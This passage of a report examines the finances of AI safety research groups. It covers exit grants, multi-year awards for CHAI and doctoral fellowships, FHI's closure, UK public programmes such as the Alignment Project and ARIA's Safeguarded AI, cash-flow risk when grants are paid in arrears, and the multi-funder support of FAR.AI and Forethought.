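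A small research group would find it hard to copy this recovery. Lightcone had a building that other groups would pay to use, and its websites had millions of visitors, some of whom felt they owed their careers to Lightcone. A team of six theorists has neither. But the building also brought expenses, because Lightcone had to pay for its renovation and find $1 million a year for the mortgage.

### What an exit grant buys

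An exit grant can be much larger relative to a group's budget than Lightcone's was. FABRIC, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded through the same programme as Lightcone, received a grant in February 2024 and later a $582,000 exit grant, which Open Philanthropy expected to cover about one year of operations. Crate Free USA, which campaigns against small cages for pigs, received a longer exit grant of $69,900 over two years.

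A year of operating money can differ greatly from another year at the old level of support. Suppose the ten-person group from earlier costs $2.5 million a year to run, has $2 million in reserves, and has just finished a grant that paid half its costs. It has no other income.

| Last grant from the departing funder | Money available | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0M | Almost 10 months |
| One more year at the old level | $3.25M | Almost 16 months |
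| One year of full operating costs | $4.5M | Almost 22 months |

A multi-year grant can take five to seven months to win, so without an exit grant the ten-person group has time for only one serious application and would have to start dismissing people soon after a refusal. With 16 months of funding, it could try again with another funder. With 22 months, the researchers could also finish and publish a project first, which might improve their chances.

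Extra time before funding ends is less useful when no other funder wants the work, and in late 2024 few funders could have replaced a large grant from Good Ventures. Other funders may also wonder whether the departing funder found a problem. Lightcone could answer by quoting Rose, who said publicly that it was reasonable to consider Lightcone one of the best places to donate. A group whose funder leaves only a line in a grants database has less evidence to reassure other funders.

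### Whether grantees should know where they stand

When a reader asked whether many groups would lose their funding under the new bar, Karnofsky said he expected more discontinuations than usual. He added that Open Philanthropy generally tries to end funding "in a way that gives organizations time to plan around the change". The grants to FABRIC and Crate Free USA are consistent with this practice, and the grant to Lightcone is too, to a lesser extent.

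Open Philanthropy apparently did not tell grantees which tier their grants were in. Several readers asked it to do so, at least privately, so that groups could judge their chances of renewal. People from Lightcone, the research organisation Rethink Priorities and the Atlas Fellowship said they would be happy for their tiers to be public, though the one from Atlas later had doubts. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said that uncertainty about Open Philanthropy's standards made the organisation more hesitant to create groups that would need the funder's money.

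Other readers saw problems with publishing the list. Open Philanthropy had made the list quickly, so a grant could easily belong one tier higher or lower. The best tier 5 grants were probably about as good as the worst in tier 4. People would treat a judgement about one grant as a judgement about the whole organisation, and leaders would spend time disputing it. One reader who had offered to disclose a tier withdrew the comment, expecting the public discussion to be poor.

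Open Philanthropy had a further reason to be careful about any feedback. According to its own *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly*, grantees who hear that the funder likes an activity occasionally return with a major proposal to do it, even when they have good reasons to think the activity is a bad idea. Open Philanthropy responded by being open about what it liked and disliked, while making clear when a comment was only a passing thought. A research group that learned why it was in tier 5 might drop an unusual line of work to reach tier 4.

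These objections are good ones against a public ranking but weaker against a private warning. Open Philanthropy had already advised its own staff against implying very long support for tier 5 projects. It could have told the grantees the same thing in one sentence, without giving a rank or asking them to change their research. The director of a borderline group could then have postponed a hire or approached other funders a year earlier. A warning has its own risks, since researchers might leave on hearing it and the grant might be renewed after all. But the director could weigh those risks, and without a warning may hire people assuming the support will continue.

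A warning based on the tiers would probably not have helped Lightcone with its largest loss. The tiers reflected how much good Open Philanthropy's staff thought a grant would do per dollar, but Good Ventures withdrew from Lightcone's whole field. If Lightcone had learned in early 2023 that it ranked highly, it might have kept more staff, but it would still have lost the funding by the end of 2024.

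## University groups: five-year awards and the limits of what money can secure

A professor can't let a doctoral student go as quickly as Lightcone closed its offices after its money ran out. A computer science doctorate takes about five years in the United States. Unless the student has a fellowship or earns money by teaching, the supervisor normally pays the tuition and stipend from grants. The planning starts well before the student arrives. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked people who wanted to start a doctorate with her in autumn 2025 to apply in autumn 2024, according to *Our People*, the staff list of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

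Even a five-year grant fully covers only the students who start in its first year. Suppose a supervisor admits two students every year and each costs $58,000 a year, roughly the average in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. During the five years, the grant has to pay for:

2 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 30 student-years, or about $1.7 million

When it ends, eight students have not finished, and they still need:

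2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 20 student-years, or about $1.2 million

A two-year grant would leave a much larger share unfunded, covering only 6 of the 20 student-years that its four students need. The supervisor would have to either stop admitting students early in the grant or rely on a renewal.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, launched CHAI in August 2016 with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy over five years. He would not have announced the centre without substantial new money, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. He had about $2.1 million from other sources, but $1.5 million of it was spread over ten years and most of the total was already committed. Russell said in remarks published by the Future of Life Institute at the launch that he hoped to find and start training excellent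 doctoral students and postdocs. Open Philanthropy thought long-term support would make recruiting them easier.

When it made this commitment, it gave only a 50 percent chance that within two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

The grant averaged $1.11 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant would therefore cover more than half of the first year's budget but only 16 percent of the eventual annual budget.

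By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 25 doctoral students and five staff, and a record six new doctoral students had joined that autumn (Russell, 2020, in *Progress Report*). *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students that academic year. At $58,000 each, 25 students would cost $1.45 million a year, more than the founding grant's yearly average.

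Other money must have covered part of the cost. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records an extra $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Some students also had their own fellowships. Even so, CHAI depended heavily on one funder. By June 2022 it had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and a combined total of about $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

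Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021, about seven months before the first five years ended. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists $11,955,246 over another five years, or $2.39 million a year, more than twice the old average. Open Philanthropy updated this figure in April 2024. The 2022 total implies that the original award was about $11.35 million, so the update probably added about $600,000.

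The new grant was meant to let CHAI expand its research and student training. Russell had planned "a modest expansion" in doctoral students and interns. The next two progress reports, Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, and Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, give these figures:

| Period | New graduate students | Completed doctorates | New postdocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 to December 2021 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
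| May 2022 to April 2023 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Ten students arrived and ten finished, so their number probably stayed about the same. The first eight arrivals seem to include the six who came in autumn 2020, before the renewal. The count is rough because it leaves out the first four months of 2022 and anyone who left without a degree. CHAI did grow in other ways. Besides the postdocs, it hired a policy fellow and a full-time senior scientist to work on recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media.

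Part of the explanation may be that a renewal has to pay for students the group has already admitted. If CHAI's 25 students had an average of two and a half years left in January 2021, finishing their doctorates would have cost about $3.6 million, or 30 percent of the new grant. Professors can also supervise only so many students, however much money they have.

CHAI's research topics followed the plan more closely than its student numbers did. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected work on how machines could learn human values, partly by observing behaviour. This grew into CHAI's main idea, the "assistance game", in which a machine tries to help a person but is uncertain about what that person wants. In 2020 Russell planned to extend the idea to many people and many machines, and to apply it to products such as recommender systems. By 2023 CHAI was publishing on all of these topics.

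Russell had also planned a theory of "embedded agency", which concerns AI systems that are part of the world they act on, but he did not include it among the main areas of work in 2023. Meanwhile, CHAI researchers had found a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the centre also paid more attention to language models and regulation. Open Philanthropy had described the grant's purpose broadly enough to allow these changes.

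The second five years ended around the start of 2026. CHAI was still active that year and invited about 250 people to its annual workshop, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

### A firm promise with an uncertain price

Open Philanthropy also supported doctoral students directly. In May 2019 it chose eight from more than 175 applicants for the Open Phil AI Fellowship and promised them five years of support. It could only estimate the total, at about $2,325,000, because it did not know future tuition or exchange rates. Seven of the students were at American universities and one was at Oxford.

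Open Philanthropy said it might update the figure once it knew the final costs, which implies that it meant to pay whatever the fellowships cost. If it had budgeted $58,000 a year for each student and costs then rose by 4 percent a year, each fellowship would cost about $24,000 more than planned, and all eight about $193,000 more. A large foundation can easily absorb that. If the award had been a fixed sum, each student or supervisor would have had to find the equivalent of five months' support. Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student whose FTX grant never arrived, had an award in dollars for fees in pounds, so a fall in the dollar could have left him short even if FTX had paid.

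The later classes varied in size and cost:

| Class | Students | Estimated cost over five years | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The cost per student probably varied partly because fellows were at different stages. Two members of the 2019 class were already in their second year, for example, and another had not yet started. For the same reason, a full year of support probably cost more than $58,000.

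The programme seems to have stopped taking new students after 2022, the latest class that Open Philanthropy lists. The next class would have come after Open Philanthropy's pause of November 2022, but the timing alone does not show that the pause was the reason. The end of the programme should have mattered little to students who already had fellowships, since even those who won a five-year award in 2022 could still count on support until 2027. But supervisors who had hoped that future students would win one had to find other money.

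### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding. It studied threats to humanity's long-term future and hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from 2006 until it closed, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in its early years FHI sometimes did less relevant research "just to pay the bills".

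Open Philanthropy relieved this pressure with £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. The institute grew to about 40 staff, started a two-year programme for young researchers and began paying for doctoral students.

But FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and the hiring freeze that followed. The faculty stopped hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

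By June 2022 FHI's staff had fallen back to its 2017 size, partly because its largest team had left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI's employment policy also made a hiring freeze more damaging. It hired people for two or three years, because it found dismissing university staff almost impossible, and offered extensions to only about 30 percent of them. If a group has 40 people on staggered three-year contracts, about 13 contracts end each year. At FHI's extension rate, about nine of those people leave, and under a hiring freeze the group can't replace them.

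FHI's former staff mostly blame the university. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and says FHI had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into its account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy has funded. It reports that FHI could not accept a grant to expand its COVID-19 forecasts, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freezes were meant to hold back FHI's work.

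Oxford has said much less. In a short statement, it said that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided after doing so to close FHI, whose "important contribution to this emerging field" it recognised. Bostrom told Ough that the university cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. In 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he wrote in 1996 and his apology for it. It let him return after concluding that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure.

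Some of the strongest criticism of FHI comes from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote to Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into that relationship and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages.

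Sandberg's complaint about the faculty's limited capacity is close to the reason Oxford gave Bostrom, but the two sides disagree about whether the faculty could have done more and whether it wanted to. The Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests but did more conventional academic work, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. This suggests that the faculty could host such a group, though perhaps not one as large and unusual as FHI. The evidence is lopsided, because many former FHI staff spoke to Ough while the faculty's chair declined to comment.

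More money would not have solved this problem, because FHI could not spend what it had. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, also had little influence over Oxford. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy for the institute, and staff told Ough that the request was badly received.

### What a host university adds and takes away

Universities usually pay their permanent professors whether or not they win outside funding, so CHAI's senior researchers risk much less when a grant ends than MIRI's do. Students and postdocs have less protection, because their posts often depend on particular awards. Universities also set the terms of employment, so FHI had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay scales even when it could afford to pay them more.

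Universities usually keep part of an award to cover overheads such as buildings and administration. If a university adds 10 percent to the direct cost of research, a $1 million award leaves about $909,000 for the research. At 50 percent it leaves $667,000, enough for about four fewer student-years. In return the group gets offices, payroll and legal staff that an independent group would have to pay for itself. CHAI also gained a place in Berkeley's main AI laboratory and a supply of strong applicants, a growing number of whom mentioned the centre when they applied. A university group can still be short of administrative help, as FHI's 308 emails show.

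The university must also approve new posts. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose main subject belonged to another faculty. CHAI got some of its help through the charity BERI. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years to support CHAI, partly to pay for machine learning researchers whom BERI hired itself. A separate two-year grant to BERI, of $500,000, was for CHAI's interns, including their stipends and computing. A third grant, of $1,126,160, paid for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator (Open Philanthropy). An outside employer can hire under its own rules, but its researchers do not get the security of a university post.

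When a grant ends before the next one begins, a department may be able to give students paid teaching or advance money against an expected award, while an independent group has only its reserves. But the university decides whether to help, and funding gaps still measurably harm university laboratories. At FHI, by contrast, the money was available but the university would not fill the posts.

A group in a dispute with its university can leave, as the Centre for the Governance of AI did, and the Centre went on to do well as an independent organisation. FHI's senior staff also considered leaving, or moving to the physics department or one of Oxford's colleges. None of these plans worked out, partly because the staff valued their association with Oxford. Before paying, a funder can prepare for such a dispute by asking which posts the university has approved and by agreeing that the researchers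 can take unspent money to a new employer.

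## Public and milestone funding: the UK programmes and the Foresight Institute

A researcher who changes university during an Alignment Project grant can't take the money with them. The funders contract with the university and end the agreement when the researcher leaves, according to the UK AI Security Institute's guide for applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Britain's public programmes pay for agreed work rather than an organisation's general running costs, so a small group has to plan around milestones and payment dates as well as the size of the award.

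### The Alignment Project's terms

The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with about £15 million, and new partners had raised this to £27 million by February 2026. The first 60 awards therefore average roughly £450,000. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the funders may consider larger ones, and most projects should last six to 24 months. AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds itself. Even a 24-month award is barely a multi-year grant. It can pay for a doctoral student's work on the project, but not for a whole doctorate.

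Applicants propose their own milestones. They first outline their deliverables and timetable in up to 500 words. Shortlisted applicants then spend three or four weeks refining the plan and budget with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigns. A separate panel assesses the full proposal, so that sponsors do not judge applications they helped to write. Once the project starts, the group typically has a monthly call with its sponsor and reports on its progress and spending. At the end, the Alignment Project team checks a final report against the agreed outcomes (AISI, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*).

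The money arrives monthly in arrears, after the group has done the work and paid for it. AISI will consider one advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI, has published a model agreement for the grants it pays for. Under it, a group must claim each month's costs by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Other funders in the coalition may use different terms.

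DSIT reviews each grant every month. The model agreement also shortens the notice for ending a grant without any fault from three months to 30 working days, so a two-year award is legally a firm commitment for only about six weeks at a time. DSIT would have little reason to abandon a project that was going well, but a director who has hired people for two years still risks losing the grant early.

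The timetable can also make hiring difficult. AISI normally expects work to begin within about two weeks of signing the agreement, and one applicant objected that this left no time to recruit. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into the project timetable or ask for a later start. A group that needs new staff should plan for recruitment in its proposal, because it has to finish within the agreed period and AISI does not guarantee extra money.

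If a group can't complete its project, AISI holds a formal review. The funders may then stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless the group has "valid reasons". AISI's guide does not define these reasons, so a group can't be sure that finding its method doesn't work counts as one. The group can reduce this risk by writing milestones that it can meet even with a negative result. For example, it could promise to test its detection method on three models and report how often the method works, instead of promising a detector that catches 90 percent of deceptive answers. AISI accepts experiments and research papers as deliverables, so the testing milestone fits its rules.

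A group with a six-month award, the shortest available, also had no second round to enter when its project ended, even if it had met every milestone. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that applications for the next round would open that summer. It later wrote on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

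### The £315,000 threshold

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how public bodies can favour particular businesses. Organisations that British law treats as enterprises can receive only small amounts of "minimal financial assistance", and AISI warns that an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of it in the past three financial years. This threshold doesn't apply to other organisations, so a university doing basic research can normally accept £1 million without reaching any limit.

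The limit applies to organisations that sell goods or services in a market, and these can include charities. AISI says the limit generally does not apply to nonprofits, but that a research body that sells AI models, for example, may count as an enterprise. An alignment nonprofit that charges companies for testing their models should therefore check its status before relying on a public grant.

Suppose such a group counts as an enterprise and has already received £200,000 from AISI's Challenge Fund, the most that fund gives to one project, according to AISI's *Grants*. If that award and the new one both count towards the limit, the group could accept only another £115,000, about a quarter of the average Alignment Project award.

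DSIT's agreement also bars groups of any size from carrying out the funded work as an economic activity or using the grant to subsidise one. A group that sells services would need accounts showing which staff time and computing the grant paid for.

### Safeguarded AI and its cancelled phase

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The programme originally aimed to make AI systems prove that their actions were safe. Experts would write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid and define which states of the grid were dangerous. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that it kept the risk below a set limit, and a simple program would check the proof.

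ARIA split the work into three parts, two of which changed a great deal:

| Part | Plan in early 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools | Theory projects, plus £14.2M for software teams over 27 to 30 months | Continued, with £18M more |
| Machine learning | Up to £1M to develop proposals, then £18M for one organisation | Cancelled before ARIA chose a winner |
| Applications | Nine first-phase teams, then full products in two to four areas | First phase continued; second phase dropped in favour of cybersecurity |

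For machine learning, ARIA planned to pay up to five teams, about £200,000 each if it funded five, to spend three and a half months preparing a full proposal. The winner would receive £18 million to run a new or existing nonprofit in Britain. The teams had to plan the nonprofit's research, legal structure, board and security, and explain how they would recruit a chief executive if they didn't have one. They also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders, who could make their support conditional on ARIA's award. Teams that didn't receive money for the preparation could still compete for the £18 million, but had to prepare at their own expense.

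ARIA stopped the competition shortly before this second phase's deadline of 1 October 2025. David Dalrymple, who was running the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon gain many of the skills that the £18 million was meant to develop. He told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no winner, and its chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

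This was a sensible decision for the programme. If Dalrymple was right, continuing would have made the teams finish long proposals and wait for a decision, only for all of them to probably be rejected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for proposals, cites a test in which ordinary language models wrote programs with proofs of correctness. They succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in one programming language but only 27 percent in another. These results give his argument some support, although modelling a power grid is much harder than writing a short program.

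The teams had more to lose than ARIA did. A team that had met the outside funding requirement could lose £21.6 million of planned income in one day, because the other donors' promises depended on ARIA's funding. Anyone who had turned down another job in order to lead the new organisation would have had to start looking again. But ARIA had warned applicants in its first call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), that it might fund no one. ARIA had therefore never committed the £18 million to any team, and a careful founder would not have hired anyone in the expectation of receiving it.

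The application teams lost their next stage in a similar way. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on safety guarantees for AI. ARIA had planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and turn them into working products by the end of 2027, but it dropped this plan and moved the money towards cybersecurity. It let all the first-phase projects finish and was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress, according to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*.

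Good results were therefore not enough to secure the next payment. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models and identified promising uses for the technology. It is still working with industrial partners, but the new call is for cybersecurity. A team in HASH's position has to win one of the few extensions, find another funder or change its subject.

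### How the remaining teams pass from one stage to the next

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools teams' part of the programme and said that these teams' contracts, funding and objectives would not change. The 22 theory projects in this part include several by small groups and independent researchers, according to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's list of funded work. One is Vanessa Kosoy's work on alignment theory at a nonprofit, the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience.

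For the software teams, ARIA awarded money for the full 27 or 30 months but planned to review each project after 12. The teams drafted quarterly milestones and revised them with ARIA's staff, who also judge the results. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for these teams, explains that ARIA can continue a project, change its direction or close it at the 12-month review. For planning, the first year's funding is therefore much safer than the rest.

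The first-year test was fairly modest. Teams building the underlying software had to work out in detail what its users needed, and teams working on the interface had to design and test a small set of features. Neither had to show that the whole programme's theory worked, so a competent team could pass even if the theory later failed.

But the cancelled competition still affected the software teams' plans, because a team can keep its contract and still lose the expected user of its work. ARIA's timetable had the winning machine learning organisation approve the teams' requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in 2027. That organisation was never created. In May 2026, the programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, still listed long-term maintenance of the software as an open question.

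ARIA also has considerable power to change a project's goals. Under its terms for individual researchers, recipients need its written agreement before they change their project, and they may not unreasonably refuse changes it requests (ARIA, 2024). This makes it easier to drop a milestone that no longer makes sense, but researchers need permission to pursue an unexpected result, and ARIA can ask for a new direction when its own priorities shift.

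The cybersecurity projects have much shorter-term goals, and each team works in eight-week cycles. The team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving it secure, then an independent team attacks it for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and agree on their next target with ARIA. If a target turns out to be a poor choice, the team loses at most two months.

These awards pay for a lot of computing but few long-term jobs. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. It expected to give each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, typically for two to four people. It allowed up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or about £1.6 million over the eight cycles between September 2026 and November 2027.

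ARIA reviews further applications in quarterly batches, one of which closes on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A team from that batch that started in January 2027 would have about 11 months, because the funding ends in November 2027 whenever a project begins. According to ARIA's current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA may make no awards in a given batch and may pause the call or close it early.

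### The Foresight Institute's grants

The Foresight Institute runs a much smaller private programme, worth $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000. Recipients include Apart Research, the nonprofit that lost its LTFF funding in 2025. The programme funds security technology, research automation, safe interaction between AI systems, and neurotechnology. It excludes general alignment research, so many alignment groups would have to propose a project in one of these four areas.

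The Foresight Institute usually pays the whole grant at once, according to its conditions for applicants, *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025). For large projects lasting several years, it may pay in instalments, releasing each one only after the group has met and reported on the previous milestones. It asks for progress reports twice a year. A small group with a one-year grant can therefore spend far less time on claims than it would under AISI's monthly system, and it doesn't have to cover costs from its own money while it waits to be reimbursed.

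The conditions for larger grants are less clear. Later payments depend on reaching milestones and using the money "wisely", and Foresight decides whether a group has done so. Its published conditions don't say how to replace a milestone that turns out to be wrong. A group should agree on a procedure in writing before it starts, such as proposing a new milestone in any six-monthly report.

Foresight also limits overheads to 10 percent of direct research costs. On a $300,000 grant, that leaves about $273,000 for research and $27,000 for overheads such as rent and accounting. If the group's real overheads are 20 percent of its research costs, it has to find another $27,000 elsewhere. A university may have much higher overheads and have to cover more of them itself. AISI, by contrast, pays all eligible costs, including the office rent and administration that directly support a project.

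Even a programme with four deadlines a year can be hard to rely on. The Foresight Institute announced on its *Secure AI Grant* page that it was changing its focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round, and that decisions might take longer than usual. An applicant who had planned to start work eight weeks after the deadline would have needed other income.

### Five people waiting for a payment

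Suppose a group of five costs £50,000 a month to run and wins a £1 million grant for 20 months of work. The grant covers everything the group spends, but the funder pays monthly in arrears.

The group starts in January and claims that month's costs in the middle of February. If DSIT takes two weeks to approve the claim and the full 30 days to pay it, the first £50,000 arrives at the end of March. By then the group has spent:

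3 × £50,000 = £150,000

A group paid in arrears needs about three months' spending of its own money, even when everyone keeps to the rules. It can't use that money for anything else until the grant ends, because each payment only replaces what it spent about three months earlier. A group that spends £50,000 a month and has £200,000 in reserves appears to have four months of runway, but £150,000 of that is tied up and the remaining £50,000 would last one month.

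If every payment comes three months late, perhaps because a reviewer questions the first milestone, the January payment arrives at the end of June, after the group has spent £300,000. Its £200,000 runs out at the end of April, so it has to borrow £100,000 or stop paying people. If only the January payment is late, the group needs at most £200,000, which is exactly what it has.

The damage from the same delay varies with the payment schedule. The table assumes that a funder takes two months to check completed work and pay for it.

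| How the £1 million arrives | Cash needed if paid on time | Cash needed if paid three months late |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | None | £150,000 |
| Half at the start, half after a review in month ten | £100,000 | £250,000 |
| Monthly, after the work | £150,000 | £300,000 |
| Every six months, after the work | £400,000 | £550,000 |

Payment in arrears therefore suits universities, which can usually pay five salaries for a few months while they wait. An independent group needs reserves, which it can't easily build from restricted grants. It may have to win general support from a private donor before it can afford to accept public money. AISI also checks applicants' finances and rejects those it considers unstable, so a group with very little cash might not be offered a grant at all.

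A loan would be fairly cheap, at about £830 a month for £100,000 borrowed at 10 percent interest. But a lender may hesitate when the group's main asset is a claim that the funder hasn't yet approved. The group could instead ask AISI for its one advance payment. An advance of £150,000 would remove the need for reserves as long as the later payments came on time. AISI also matches some independent researchers with a host organisation that receives the grant for them, and a host with enough cash could pay salaries while waiting for payment.

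If none of these is possible, the group can start smaller. A team of three would cost £30,000 a month, so it would need £90,000 if payments are on time and £180,000 if they are three months late. The group's £200,000 would cover either. It could hire the other two people once it has seen from the first few payments how long the funder takes to pay, provided its proposal included the later start dates.

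The notice period creates a separate risk. If the five researchers have contracts with three months' notice and DSIT ends the grant with six weeks' notice, the group has to pay them for about seven weeks after the grant ends. This would cost roughly £80,000, even if DSIT paid every claim up to the last day. The director could offer shorter notice periods, but that would make the jobs less attractive to people with safer offers.

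## FAR.AI and Forethought: hiring on money from several funders

If one funder pays late, a group can still pay its staff with money it has already received from another. FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit founded in 2022 that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and ways to fix them, appears to have this protection. In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* named five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It expected the mix of funders to help it offer long-term posts and "weather funding environment changes".

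### What FAR.AI's money is for

Nearly all the new money came from one of the five funders. Open Philanthropy awarded FAR.AI $28,675,000 over three years in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies the funder's grant record. That is 96 percent of FAR.AI's $30 million total. Open Philanthropy had also given FAR.AI $6.65 million for events that April. FAR.AI probably left that grant out of its total, since the two grants add up to $35.3 million.

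These are the Open Philanthropy grants that should still have been running in late 2026, if each began when the funder awarded it:

| Awarded | Purpose | Amount | Average per year | Probable end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | General support | $2.16M | $0.72M | April 2027 |
| 2024 | FAR.Labs, a shared office | $1.70M | $0.57M | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Events and other field-building | $6.65M | $3.33M | April 2027 |
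| September 2025 | Research team, fellowships, governance team | $28.68M | $9.56M | September 2028 |

Of these four grants, FAR.AI can spend only the first as it likes. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) puts that grant at $720,000 a year, about 5 percent of the four grants' combined $14.2 million a year. SFF recommended another $919,000 in general support in 2025. FAR.AI has also received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to other researchers, as its *Grantmaking* page explains, but it can't use that money for its own salaries.

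The restrictions left gaps in FAR.AI's funding even after such a large award. In an autumn newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI asked for up to $4 million more a year for work its existing donors did not cover. This included attacking AI models to find their weaknesses and studying whether the models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. FAR.AI then won a European Commission contract to assess weapons risks with two other nonprofits over the next year. It announced the contract in *From Discovery to Deployment*, where it also said it wanted more support from outside the usual AI safety funders.

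Three of the four grants, those for general support, the office and events, end in 2027. Together they average about $4.6 million a year, a third of the total. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) describes the largest of the three, a two-year award for events that is almost four times the size of the previous one, which was $1.8 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, 2024). A large renewal can take five to seven months, so FAR.AI would have needed to start applying between September and November 2026 to avoid a gap in April 2027. The research grant funds its researchers for another year and a half, but FAR.AI would need the funder's permission to spend that money on events staff.

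### How far the hiring has got

In late November 2026, FAR.AI's *Team* page listed 25 technical staff. Twenty had the title Member of Technical Staff, and the others included a programme manager and an infrastructure engineer. FAR.AI had made about two thirds of the planned increase if all 25 count as researchers, or one third if only the 20 do. It had originally given itself 18 months, until about April 2027, to double the team.

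Lack of money probably wasn't the main obstacle. The September grant averages $319,000 a year for each of 30 researchers, which is close to Forethought's full cost per post, although it also has to pay for fellows and the governance team. FAR.AI had this commitment before it announced the target, so finding and keeping suitable people probably took longer than it hoped. FAR.AI welcomed 13 new colleagues in its two newsletters from late 2025 and early 2026, and ten of them were still on the page in November. A chief operating officer and a head of communications were among the three no longer listed.

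FAR.AI also planned paid fellowships of three to six months that could lead to permanent jobs. These let FAR.AI and the fellow try working together before FAR.AI commits to years of salary. The staff page had no separate section for the governance team, though some of the technical staff may do governance work.

Slow hiring makes the grant last longer. If FAR.AI spent a year with ten fewer researchers than planned, it would save about $3.2 million, enough to pay the full team of 30 for another four months. Because the grant is restricted, FAR.AI might need an extension to use the savings after September 2028.

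### Forethought's two budgets

When Forethought asked donors for money in late 2025, it presented two budgets for 2026, a baseline of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts and an expansion budget of $5.1 million for about 16. It already had enough to pay for the baseline until mid-December 2026. To reach June 2027, it needed another $2.4 million for the baseline or $3.9 million for the expansion.

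The $1.5 million difference is what the larger team would cost over 18 months:

$1.0M for 2026 + $0.5M for the first half of 2027 = $1.5M

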